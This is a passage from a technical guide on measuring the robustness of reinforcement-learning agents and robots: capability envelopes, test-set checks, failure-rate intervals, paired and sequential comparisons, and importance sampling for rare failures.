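A robot's average score over mixed terrain doesn't show how high a step it can climb. To measure limits like this, Gilewicz and colleagues increase one terrain feature in six equal increments up to the end of its range and leave everything else flat. They run 64 levels at each value. The capability envelope is the largest value at which the robot still succeeds half of the time.

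Suppose the range for upward stairs ends at 5 centimetres, so the six heights are about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5, 3.3, 4.2 and 5 centimetres. A robot succeeds on 68, 66, 62, 54, 38 and 20 percent of levels at these heights, respectively. Its success rate crosses 50 percent a quarter of the way from the fourth height to the fifth, so the envelope is about 3.5 centimetres. If the robot had failed more than half the time at the first height, the envelope would be zero.

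On Go1, the envelope for upward stairs was 4.1 centimetres with Terrain-CL, 3.9 with ACCEL and 3.6 with SFL. Gaps were harder. Go1's envelope for them didn't exceed 2.7 centimetres with any curriculum, and Go2 and Spot couldn't reliably cross even the smallest gap.

An envelope that reaches the end of the tested range is censored, like an episode that reaches its time limit without a failure. On W01-TEK, all but one of the curricula reached the 10-centimetre maximum on rough ground, so their real limits could be anywhere above that.

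Envelopes don't cover combinations of features either. With Terrain-CL, W01-TEK reached or nearly reached the end of the range for every feature separately, but it succeeded only 43.5 percent of the time on full-difficulty levels, which mix features.

An agent's envelope also depends on its performance on flat ground. The Go1 agents trained with PAIRED+BiBC succeeded on 24.6 percent of random levels, but their envelope was zero for all seven features because their success rate on flat ground was only 38.7 percent, already below the 50 percent threshold. A tester could instead find where success falls to half its rate on flat ground.

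### Checking a test set

The first check is for unsolvable levels, which inflate every agent's failure rate. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) generates both a level and an instruction for the agent to follow. An instruction to open a red door is impossible to follow in a level with no doors. Choosing instructions that mention only objects in the level helps, but the key to a locked door may still be out of reach. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues point out that guaranteeing a problem is solvable may require solving it while generating it.

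In a small maze, the tester can check that a level is solvable by searching for a path to the goal. For robots, Gilewicz and colleagues use a weaker check: they count a level as solvable if any training run on that robot succeeds there at least once. With 14 curricula, five runs per curriculum and four attempts per run, agents attempt each level 280 times. The researchers then score the agents on a separate set of attempts, so that a lucky success doesn't both qualify a level and raise the score.

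Excluding levels that no run solved raised Terrain-CL's success rate at full difficulty only from 43.5 to 44.4 percent on W01-TEK, but from 5.0 to 8.8 percent on Barkour. The Barkour increase suggests that no run solved roughly four in ten of the Barkour levels. A better agent might solve some of the excluded levels, so the tester should report results with and without them.

The task can also limit success on every level. The quadrupeds follow random speed and turning commands, and some commands keep a robot from getting far enough from its starting point to succeed. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that robots following their commands perfectly would succeed in only about 62 percent of cases for Spot, 70 percent for Go1 and Go2, and 95 percent for Barkour. With Terrain-CL, Go1 fails on 38 percent of random levels and Barkour on 40 percent. On flat ground, Go1 still fails 31 percent of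 the time but Barkour only 7 percent, so terrain accounts for far more of Barkour's failures. Running the agent on the easiest possible level is an easy way to detect limits set by the task.

Near-duplicates of training levels cause the opposite error, because an agent can solve them from memory. Different seeds can produce the same level. If a tester draws 1,000 test mazes at random from the 13,800 possible five-by-five mazes, about 14 will exactly match one of 200 training mazes. The tester should compare complete level descriptions and remove exact matches. Plotting success against the distance to the most similar training level will show whether near-matches are easier.

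The same comparison shows that 16 of the quadruped suite's 28 combinations of family and strength have a slope, stair height or block height within the range available for training. These levels are unusual because everything else is flat, but a robot that handles them hasn't necessarily extrapolated to steeper or higher terrain. The 10-, 15- and 20-centimetre trenches test extrapolation more clearly, since training gaps were at most 6 centimetres wide.

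Repeated tuning on the test set also makes results look too good. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent on the same 200 levels and keeps the best. Even if every version has a true success rate of 80 percent and their results vary independently, the best one will typically score about 85 percent. Developers can check for this by keeping a second set of levels unused until the end and running only the chosen agent on it. The organisers of the 2020 Procgen competition went further and made four new games for the evaluation in addition to the 16 public ones, as *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* describes.

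Levels that are too easy or too hard don't separate agents. On Spot, all 14 curricula scored between 14.1 and 17.9 percent on random levels at d = 0.25, so the ranking means little. A pilot test with one weak and one strong agent, on levels that the main test won't reuse, can show which difficulties separate them. Gilewicz and colleagues made d = 0.25 their main difficulty because four of the five robots rarely succeeded at full difficulty. They still published the full-difficulty results, which a reader needs if the real terrain is that hard. If the real job is easy and every agent nearly always succeeds, the tester should keep the easy levels and run more episodes instead of making the levels unrealistically hard.

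Hand-picked sets have a different weakness, which is that their average score doesn't estimate the failure rate for any real mixture of levels. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues designed 150 problems to test abilities such as planning and exploration, and also tested their agents on a large random sample of problems. Agents trained with edited problems had about the same final score on the hand-designed set as agents trained without them. But they generally did better on the hardest problems in the sample, a difference the researchers would have missed if they had used only the hand-designed set.

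A tester can make a hand-picked set more useful by publishing the result for each family of levels. If a robot succeeds on 90 percent of slopes and 20 percent of trenches, its failure rate is 45 percent when both families have equal weight. At a site where 2 percent of routes cross a trench and the rest are slopes, the failure rate would be 11.4 percent. The site's owner can calculate this only if the tester reports the two success rates separately.

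## Estimating a failure rate and comparing agents

If k of N test episodes end in failure, the obvious estimate of the failure rate is k/N. A second test on fresh levels would give a slightly different figure. When the episodes are independent, the typical size of this chance error, known as the standard error, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

If the true failure rate is 1 percent, an estimate from 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.31 percentage points, or 31 percent of the failure rate. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of the failure rate takes about 9,900 episodes. Much rarer failures call for other methods, such as importance sampling, which makes failures more common during the test and corrects the estimate afterwards.

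### Intervals and the zero-failure bound

Testers often report the estimated failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95 percent confidence interval. For 10 failures in 1,000 episodes, this gives 0.4 to 1.6 percent. This shortcut works badly when failures are rare. With no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, it is:

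(k + z²/2)/(N + z²) ± z/(N + z²) × √(k(N − k)/N + z²/4)

For 10 failures in 1,000 episodes, the Wilson interval runs from 0.54 to 1.83 percent. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 0.48 to 1.83 percent. It is a little wider because it guarantees at least 95 percent coverage whatever the true rate is. Either interval is fine for most tests.

If an agent has no failures in N independent episodes, the tester can still put an upper bound on its failure rate. An agent with failure rate p gets through all N episodes with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent with N = 1,000 gives p ≈ 0.003, so the tester can rule out rates above 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. This upper bound is approximately 3/N.

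That bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided exact interval is slightly higher, at 0.37 percent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a two-sided example from robotics, where trials are expensive. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower bound on the success rate is 83.2 percent, so the robot's failure rate could be as high as about one in six.

### Repeated episodes on the same level

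These formulas require independent episodes. Ten episodes on one maze usually aren't independent, because an agent that fails a maze once will probably fail it again.

Agents A and B from the first section each fail in 10 percent of episodes. A's failures are spread evenly across levels, while B always fails on a tenth of the levels and never on the rest. If each agent plays ten episodes on each of 100 levels, all 1,000 of A's episodes add information about its failure rate. B's 1,000 episodes contain only as much information as 100 would, because the last nine on each level repeat the result of the first.

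Most agents fall somewhere between the two. The within-level correlation, ρ (rho), is the variance of the failure probability p(π, ℓ) across levels, divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 for A and 1 for B. With m episodes on each level, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten episodes per level and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 episodes therefore give as much information as 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent ones. If the estimated failure rate is 10 percent, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.95 if all 1,000 episodes were independent.

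The same 1,000 episodes are worth more when the tester spreads them over more levels, as these figures for ρ = 0.5 show:

| Levels | Episodes per level | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |

To see why, write the variance of the estimate for L levels as:

variance = p(1 − p)/L × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Running more episodes per level shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With 100 levels and ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of episodes would give no more information than L/ρ = 200 independent ones. Going from 10 episodes per level to 20 doubles the total number of episodes but raises the equivalent number of independent episodes only from 182 to 190. Doubling the number of levels instead, with 10 episodes on each, raises it to 364.

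New levels may cost something to prepare. If preparing one costs as much as running C episodes, the best number of episodes per level for a given budget is:

m = √(C × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

In a simulator, C is close to zero, so one episode per level is best. If rebuilding a physical obstacle course takes as long as nine runs, the best number of runs per course is three when ρ is 0.5 and nine when ρ is 0.1.

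Repeating levels is still useful because a tester can't estimate ρ or identify the worst levels without repeats. Also, if a delivery robot will only ever use the 100 routes in the test, those routes are not a sample of a larger set, so running more episodes on them is the right way to improve the failure-rate estimate.

A tester can get a valid standard error without calculating ρ by taking the standard deviation of the failure rates on each level and dividing it by √L. The tester can also use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws levels at random with replacement, keeps all the episodes from each drawn level, and recalculates the failure rate. *NS-VLA* (2026) does this with robot tasks as the clusters, but it has only ten tasks, which give a rough interval at best.

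### One agent or an algorithm

The intervals so far describe one trained agent. For a claim about an algorithm, each training run counts as one observation, however many episodes its agent plays.

The quadruped study shows how much scores can vary between training runs. Each trained agent played 16,384 episodes on random levels with the robot W01-TEK, so chance within the test had little effect on its score. Across five training runs, Gilewicz and colleagues report a mean of 90.2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.7 points for easy domain randomisation, and a mean of 70.3 percent with a standard deviation of 26.4 points for PAIRED+BiBC.

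A standard 95 percent interval for the mean of five runs is the mean ± 2.78 × standard deviation/√5. This gives 89.3 to 91.1 percent for easy domain randomisation, but about 38 to 103 percent for PAIRED+BiBC. The mean cannot exceed 100 percent, so the formula is unsuitable here, and five runs are far too few to estimate this method's average precisely.

Papers don't always state which kind of uncertainty a ± figure represents. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a report on robot policies, states that its ± figures describe how much the difference between two methods varied across three training seeds, and that they should not be read as the uncertainty of an individual model's success rate.

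### Summaries across tasks and training runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to imitate typical papers, which compare algorithms using only a few runs. The median score across games varied so much between sets that a paper could easily rank two algorithms in the wrong order. A reliable median took about 50 to 100 runs, which few laboratories can afford.

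They recommend four tools:

- The interquartile mean pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.
- The stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval by drawing runs with replacement separately within each task. It worked well with 10 runs per task, but its intervals were too narrow with 3.
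- A performance profile shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceeded it.
- The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks.

The last of these, applied to the Procgen games, showed that several published improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

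The interquartile mean is a poor choice for a robustness test because it discards the lowest scores, which the test is meant to examine. Suppose an algorithm scores zero in all ten runs on 3 of the 16 Procgen games and does well on the rest. Those 30 scores are 19 percent of the total, so they all fall in the lowest quarter and are dropped. The interquartile mean would be the same if they were mediocre instead of zero, but a performance profile would show the difference.

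The probability of improvement has a similar weakness because it doesn't measure the size of each win or loss. If an algorithm beats another by one point in 90 percent of comparisons and fails catastrophically in the other 10 percent, its probability of improvement is still 90 percent.

Chan and colleagues had earlier proposed measures that account for the worst outcomes. These measures pair the interquartile range with conditional value at risk (CVaR), both across training runs and across repeated episodes by one frozen agent. Other measures track sudden drops in performance during training.

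Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs each, and ran each final agent for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median scores but did relatively poorly on dispersion and CVaR across episodes after training.

Current studies use parts of both approaches. Bates and colleagues kept CVaR but ran many more test episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the worst 5 percent contains 50 episodes, compared with one or two if they had run only 30. Gilewicz and colleagues used the interquartile mean, stratified bootstrap and probability of improvement to summarise results across robots, and reported CVaR separately.

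Agarwal and colleagues' advice to avoid significance tests has had less influence. They object that calling a result "significant or not" hides the size of the effect, and that a non-significant result doesn't show that two algorithms are equal. Gilewicz and colleagues still use such tests within each robot. Statistical practice was weaker to begin with in research on physical robots. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

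### A comparison from counts to conclusion

When two agents play the same levels, easy and hard levels affect both, so part of the chance variation cancels out. In a simulator, the tester only has to reuse the level seeds, but recreating the same conditions for physical robots takes more care. In the example evaluation in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), the evaluator used an image overlay to put objects back in the same ten starting arrangements and ran each policy twice from each arrangement. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) also randomised the order of the policies and kept the evaluators from knowing which one they were watching.

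In this invented example, a tester compares agents K and L on 1,000 unseen mazes, with one episode per agent on each maze. Before the test, the tester decides to count both lava and timeouts as failures and to use a 5 percent significance threshold.

| | L succeeds | L fails |
|---|---|---|
| K succeeds | 930 | 12 |
| K fails | 28 | 30 |

K fails on 58 mazes and L on 42, so their failure rates are 5.8 and 4.2 percent. The Wilson intervals are 4.5 to 7.4 percent for K and 3.1 to 5.6 percent for L. These overlap, and a test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.10.

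McNemar's test uses the pairing. It includes only the 40 mazes on which exactly one agent failed, because the other 960 don't favour either agent. If K and L were equally reliable, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on any of these 40 mazes. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12, in either direction, would then be 0.017, which is below the threshold.

The p-value doesn't show the size of the difference, so the tester also needs an interval. With b = 28, c = 12 and N = 1,000, the standard error of the difference is:

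√(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N = 0.0063

The difference is therefore 1.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.4 to 2.8 points. The tester can conclude that L fails less often than K on mazes from this distribution, although the advantage may be small.

This conclusion is about two trained agents. To compare the algorithms behind them, the tester trains each algorithm four more times and runs the new agents on the same mazes. The failure rates for K's algorithm are 5.8, 4.1, 7.2, 3.9 and 5.5 percent, with an average of 5.3 percent. For L's algorithm they are 4.2, 6.3, 3.5, 5.1 and 4.4 percent, with an average of 4.7 percent. Welch's method, which treats each training run as one observation, gives an interval of −1.2 to 2.4 percentage points for the difference. The interval includes zero, so the tester can't say which algorithm is better, even though agent L is better than agent K.

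If the tester had run several episodes per maze, McNemar's test on the individual episodes would have been wrong, for the reasons given above. The tester would instead need to calculate the difference between the agents' failure rates on each maze and treat those differences as the observations. The differences can also show on which mazes each agent fails less often, for example in a level-by-level domination plot.

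*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison between a new robot-control method and an existing model, π0.5, on 10,030 simulated scenarios. The new method succeeded in 661 scenarios where π0.5 failed, and failed in 484 where π0.5 succeeded. Its success rate was only 1.8 percentage points higher, but with so many scenarios the p-value is about 0.0000002. The p-value does not show whether retraining would give the same gain, so the paper checks other training seeds separately. On one of the three groups of tasks it rechecked, all three seeds showed a gain, but only one gain was significant by itself.

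Paired counts can also compare agents on each kind of disturbance separately. In the changed-camera tests in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), one version of a new method solved 71 tasks that its baseline failed and failed 9 that the baseline solved. For another version, the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Many comparisons

At a 5 percent significance threshold, about one in 20 comparisons between equal agents gives a false positive. The 14 curricula in the quadruped study form 91 pairs, so about four or five pairs would appear significantly different even if all the curricula were equally good.

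The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If K against L had been one of five comparisons, the threshold would have been 1 percent, and the p-value of 0.017 would not have been significant. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next smallest with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while all three are significant under Holm.

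Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. For most purposes, Chan and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant. This suits a tester who is screening many algorithms and will retest the promising ones.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) measures how well robot policies perform when their hardware changes. Average success differed by 19 percentage points between a tilted camera and a mismatched control frequency. This difference is about three standard errors, which would be convincing in a single planned comparison, but after Holm's correction the p-value was 0.078.

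### When to stop testing

Checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are significant makes a false alarm more likely. If two agents are equally good and a tester checks the accumulated results five times at regular intervals, using a 5 percent threshold each time, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent. Adding episodes after a disappointing result causes the same problem.

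The simplest solution is to fix the number of episodes in advance. When episodes take a lot of time or money, a sequential test lets the tester check the results after every trial without raising the false-alarm rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test, STEP, for comparing success rates. The tester first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-alarm rate. STEP then calculates whether to declare a winner or continue for every possible pair of success counts after each trial. By default, it spreads the permitted risk of a false alarm evenly over the trials.

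| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum trials per policy | Trials before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, real robot | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, real robot | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The false-alarm limit was 5 percent for the real robots and 1 percent for the simulations. The carrot test compared one policy under two conditions, with distracting objects more common in one than the other. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if the true rates were 59 and 68 percent, a confident decision could take up to about 500 trials per condition, far more than most robotics studies use.

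STEP also assumes independent trials, but the towel test used only five starting arrangements, repeated ten times each. The result is good evidence about those five arrangements. If ρ were 0.5, the 50 trials would give as much information about performance on other arrangements as roughly nine independent trials.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to returns and partial credit. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by:

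1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ (xi) is the size of the bet, which the method adjusts using earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore declare an improvement as soon as the stake reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

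This limits how often the test declares an improvement when there is none. It doesn't limit the probability that a declared improvement is false, although the paper's main theorem states it that way. That probability also depends on how many of the new policies a team tries are really better.

Comparing policies by partial credit often took fewer trials than comparing them by success rate. For a robot cutting an apple, N-SCORE detected a difference in partial credit after 29 trials per policy, while no method detected a difference in success rate within 50. A tester interested in failures still has to compare failure rates.

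*VLA Foundry* (2026), a toolkit for training robot policies, includes the sequential test STEP in its evaluation dashboard. A tester who also wants to report the size of the difference between two agents should run all the planned episodes, because stopping as soon as one agent is clearly ahead tends to exaggerate its lead.

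## Estimating failure rates too low for ordinary testing

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, a tester who draws levels at random has to run 1/p episodes on average to see the first failure. If an agent fails once in 110,000 episodes on average, a tester who runs 110,000 episodes still has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about 330,000 episodes.

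A single failure still gives only a crude estimate. To shrink the standard error to a fraction ε of the failure rate, the tester needs about this many episodes:

N = 1/(p × ε²)

With ε = 0.1, this agent would need 11 million episodes. Halving the failure rate doubles the number of episodes, so a better agent takes longer to test. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same problem for self-driving cars, where dangerous events are rare and depend on many variables.

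### A predictor trained on weaker agents

The alternative is to run more episodes on levels where failure is likely and correct the result afterwards. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed this approach for reinforcement-learning agents after finding that even a test that uses as much computing as the agent's training can be too small. They use a failure predictor, a learned function that takes a level's description and estimates the probability that the agent fails on that level. Because the agent is frozen, the failure probability p(π, ℓ) depends only on the level and can be written as f(ℓ).

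A predictor has to learn from examples of failures, which is exactly what the tester lacks. If the agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, a record of 100,000 episodes will usually contain one failure or none. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from earlier and weaker versions of the agent, which fail much more often. Training produces these episodes anyway, so they cost nothing extra:

1. During training, record each level and whether the agent failed on it.
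2. Train the predictor on this record.
3. Freeze the agent and the predictor.
4. Use the predictor to choose levels for testing the final agent.

A predictor trained on weak agents will overestimate how often the final agent fails. This does no harm if it overestimates by the same factor on every level, because only the ratios between levels affect which ones the tester draws. Suppose a half-trained walking robot falls mostly on steep stairs. The predictor will work well if the finished robot also falls mostly on steep stairs, even if a thousand times less often, but badly if the finished robot has mastered stairs and falls only on ice.

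The simplest use of the predictor is to search for a failure. The tester generates a large batch of levels, scores them all with the predictor, runs the agent on the level with the highest score, and repeats with new batches until the agent fails. Scoring a level takes much less compute than running an episode, so the tester can score thousands of levels for each one tested. Any failure it finds is real, even if the predictor is poor, but the search doesn't give a failure rate.

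### Importance sampling

To estimate the rate, the tester still favours risky levels but gives each failure there less weight. This is called importance sampling. Let P(ℓ) be the probability of level ℓ under the level distribution, and q(ℓ) the probability with which the tester actually draws it. The weight of an episode on that level is:

w(ℓ) = P(ℓ)/q(ℓ)

Each test episode has a weight w, which is the normal probability of its level divided by the probability that the tester draws it. If the tester draws a level ten times as often as normal, a failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the average of w × F over the N test episodes, where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

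This estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals the true failure rate on average over many repeated tests. To see why, add up the contributions of all levels:

Σ q(ℓ) × [P(ℓ)/q(ℓ)] × f(ℓ) = Σ P(ℓ) × f(ℓ) = p

The q cancels, so the result holds for any q, as long as the tester has some chance of drawing every level on which the agent can fail. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies from test to test.

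The variance of a single weighted outcome is the average of its square minus p². Since F is 0 or 1, F² is the same as F, and the variance is:

Σ P(ℓ)² × f(ℓ)/q(ℓ) − p²

The best q makes the sum as small as possible while its own probabilities add up to 1. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives a lower limit:

Σ P(ℓ)² × f(ℓ)/q(ℓ) ≥ (Σ P(ℓ) × √f(ℓ))²

The two sides are equal only when q(ℓ) is proportional to P(ℓ) × √f(ℓ). The tester should therefore draw each level in proportion to its normal probability times the square root of its failure probability.

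Suppose the agent fails with probability 0.0001 on 99 percent of levels and 0.1 on the other 1 percent. Its overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011.

| | Easy levels | Hard levels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the level distribution, P | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability, f | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| P × √f | 0.0099 | 0.0032 |
| Best share of test episodes, q | 76% | 24% |
| Weight, P/q | 1.31 | 0.041 |

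The variance per episode is about 0.00110 in ordinary testing and 0.00017 with these shares, so importance sampling needs about 6.5 times fewer episodes. To reach a standard error of 10 percent of the failure rate, importance sampling needs 14,000 episodes instead of 91,000.

In a test of 14,000 episodes, the tester might see 340 failures on hard levels and one on an easy level. The estimated failure rate would be (340 × 0.0413 + 1 × 1.306)/14,000, or about 0.0011. The easy failure counts as much as about 32 hard ones. The intervals for ordinary counts don't apply to weighted failures, but the tester can get a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of w × F by √N.

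Drawing levels in proportion to the failure probability f, rather than its square root, would send 91 percent of the episodes to hard levels but give exactly the same variance as ordinary testing. The easy levels would get so few episodes that each failure on them would have a weight of 11, which cancels the gain from testing the hard levels more often. Many papers give this rule as the ideal. They are right if the description fixes everything that happens in the episode, because f is then 0 or 1 and equals its square root.

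In practice, the tester doesn't know f and uses the predictor's estimate instead. One way to draw the levels is to generate them as usual and keep each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. The weight of a level is the average of this square root over many generated levels, divided by the square root for that level.

### What the method found

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on simulated humanoids, which must not fall over, and simulated cars, which must not crash. To evaluate the estimates, they counted how many episodes it took to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 percent confidence.

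| Goal | Ordinary testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure of the median humanoid agent | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Estimate a humanoid's failure rate | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |
| Estimate a driver's failure rate | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |

The figure of 510,000 episodes is about what theory predicts. An agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes will fail 4.6 times on average in 510,000. The estimated failure rate is within a factor of three of the true rate if the agent fails between 2 and 13 times, which happens about 95 percent of the time.

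The predictor made finding a humanoid failure about 3,300 times faster, but estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster. A search can concentrate on the levels with the highest predicted risk, while an estimate also has to cover ordinary levels, where failures are rarer but may still add up. Likewise, in the example with easy and hard levels, testing only hard levels would find a failure in 10 episodes instead of about 910, which is 91 times faster. The gain for estimating the rate is 6.5 times.

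In ordinary testing, 36 of 50 agents had no failures. The tests could put an upper bound on these agents' failure rates, but couldn't show which agent was the safest. Picking the agent that had trained the longest wouldn't have solved this, because robustness did not rise steadily over training. To find the safest version, a developer has to estimate the failure rates of several, and importance sampling makes that feasible.

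### When the predictor is wrong

The final agent may fail in ways that the weaker agents never did, perhaps because they always fell before reaching the part of the level where the problem occurs, or because later training introduced a new weakness. The predictor will then give some dangerous levels a very low score, so the tester will rarely draw them.

Suppose the example also has a third kind of level, which makes the agent fail half the time. These levels are one in 1,000 and were previously counted as easy. They raise the true failure rate to 0.0016, but the predictor gives them a failure probability of only 0.00000001. In a test of 14,000 episodes, the tester has about a 10 percent chance of drawing any of them.

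About 95 percent of such tests will record no failure on the hidden levels and give an estimate near 0.0011, with a narrow 95 percent interval of roughly 0.0009 to 0.0013 that doesn't contain the true rate. In nearly all the other tests, a single failure with a weight of about 130 will raise the estimate to 0.0104, more than six times too high. The average over all tests is correct, but a tester who runs only one will probably underestimate the risk and see no sign of the error.

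Uesato and colleagues answer this objection partly by pointing out that the weights keep the estimate unbiased even when the predictor is poor, so in principle a bad predictor only means that the test requires more episodes. Their experiments also showed that the failures of weaker agents predicted those of the agent under test well enough for far fewer episodes to be needed in two quite different tasks. Both points are fair, but an unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single test, and two tasks can't show how often new kinds of failure appear elsewhere.

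One precaution is to draw some of the levels from the ordinary level distribution, which statisticians call defensive sampling. If a fifth of the levels are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 5. In the original example with two kinds of level, this reduces the saving only from 6.5 times to 6.4 times. With the hidden levels included, a test of 14,000 episodes would now have about a three-quarters chance of producing at least one failure on them. A tester who distrusts the predictor can also raise its estimates to a power smaller than one half, which spreads the episodes more evenly, with a power of zero giving ordinary testing.

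No sampling method can correct a wrong level distribution. If hard levels make up 2 percent of real use instead of 1 percent, the true failure rate in the original example is 0.0021, nearly double the estimate. The tester can recalculate the weights for a new level distribution without running more episodes if the log contains each level's description and the probability of drawing it. But the new estimate may be imprecise if the original test rarely drew the levels that turn out to be common.

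### Methods that need a graded score

Engineers had long been estimating how often rare failures occur in other systems. The survey by Corso and colleagues covers two of the main methods, the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting. Both need a score for how close each episode came to failure, but they don't need a record of weaker agents.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used the cross-entropy method on self-driving software. Their score was the shortest time to collision during an episode, meaning how soon the car would have hit something if nothing had changed. An episode counted as dangerous if this fell below a threshold. The method works as follows:

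1. Draw several thousand traffic situations from the current sampling distribution, starting with ordinary traffic.
2. Take the most dangerous 1 percent, even if none of them is below the threshold yet.
3. Adjust the sampling distribution to make situations like these more common, using weights to account for how the tester drew them.
4. Repeat until dangerous episodes are common, then draw a final sample and weight it as before.

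The simulation covered a two-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway with six vehicles. About 500 random numbers determined the starting positions and speeds and the other drivers' behaviour. Under the adjusted sampling distribution, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and the vehicles behind it drove 20 percent faster.

The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous episodes as ordinary sampling, but the gain in precision was sometimes modest. At the strictest threshold reported for the first of two driving programs, both methods gave an estimate of 20 dangerous episodes per million from 100,000 episodes, with a standard error of 14 for ordinary sampling and 9 for the cross-entropy method. At the loosest threshold, where dangerous episodes were about a hundred times more common, the cross-entropy method was no more precise than ordinary sampling.

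The choice of score also affected which events counted as dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, so being hit from the side gave a lower value than being hit from the front or back. The episodes rated most dangerous therefore included many sideswipes. They also point out that the estimated rate is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate. They built their model from recordings of real drivers, but ordinary driving may show little about how people behave just before an accident.

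Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, divides a rare failure into a chain of less rare events. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) describes it as writing the failure probability as a product of conditional probabilities. Suppose that a robot must not touch an obstacle, and the tester records its smallest distance to one in each episode. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, the robot comes within 50 centimetres in 100. The tester makes small random changes to those 100 to produce 1,000 new episodes that also come within 50 centimetres, and the robot comes within 20 centimetres in a tenth of them. If there are five stages like this before contact, the probability of contact is:

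p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

This takes 5,000 episodes, while an ordinary test of the same size would have a 95 percent chance of recording no contact. The new episodes resemble the ones they came from, so the 5,000 provide less information than 5,000 independent episodes would. *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025) gives an example in which five variables start at 1 and must not fall below 0, with intermediate thresholds at 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

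Uesato and colleagues explain that both methods don't work if the only information about an episode is whether the agent failed. If none of 5,000 episodes ends in failure, they all have the same score, so there is no most dangerous 1 percent to learn from and no intermediate threshold to cross. The researchers therefore turned to weaker agents, whose failures provide information that the final agent's results don't. Where a trustworthy graded score exists, the older methods can be used without assuming that weak and strong agents fail in similar places.

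Even with a graded score, the cross-entropy method can miss some kinds of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that its estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. If the first dangerous episodes all come from one region, the sampling distribution may move there and leave the others out.

### Disturbances at every step

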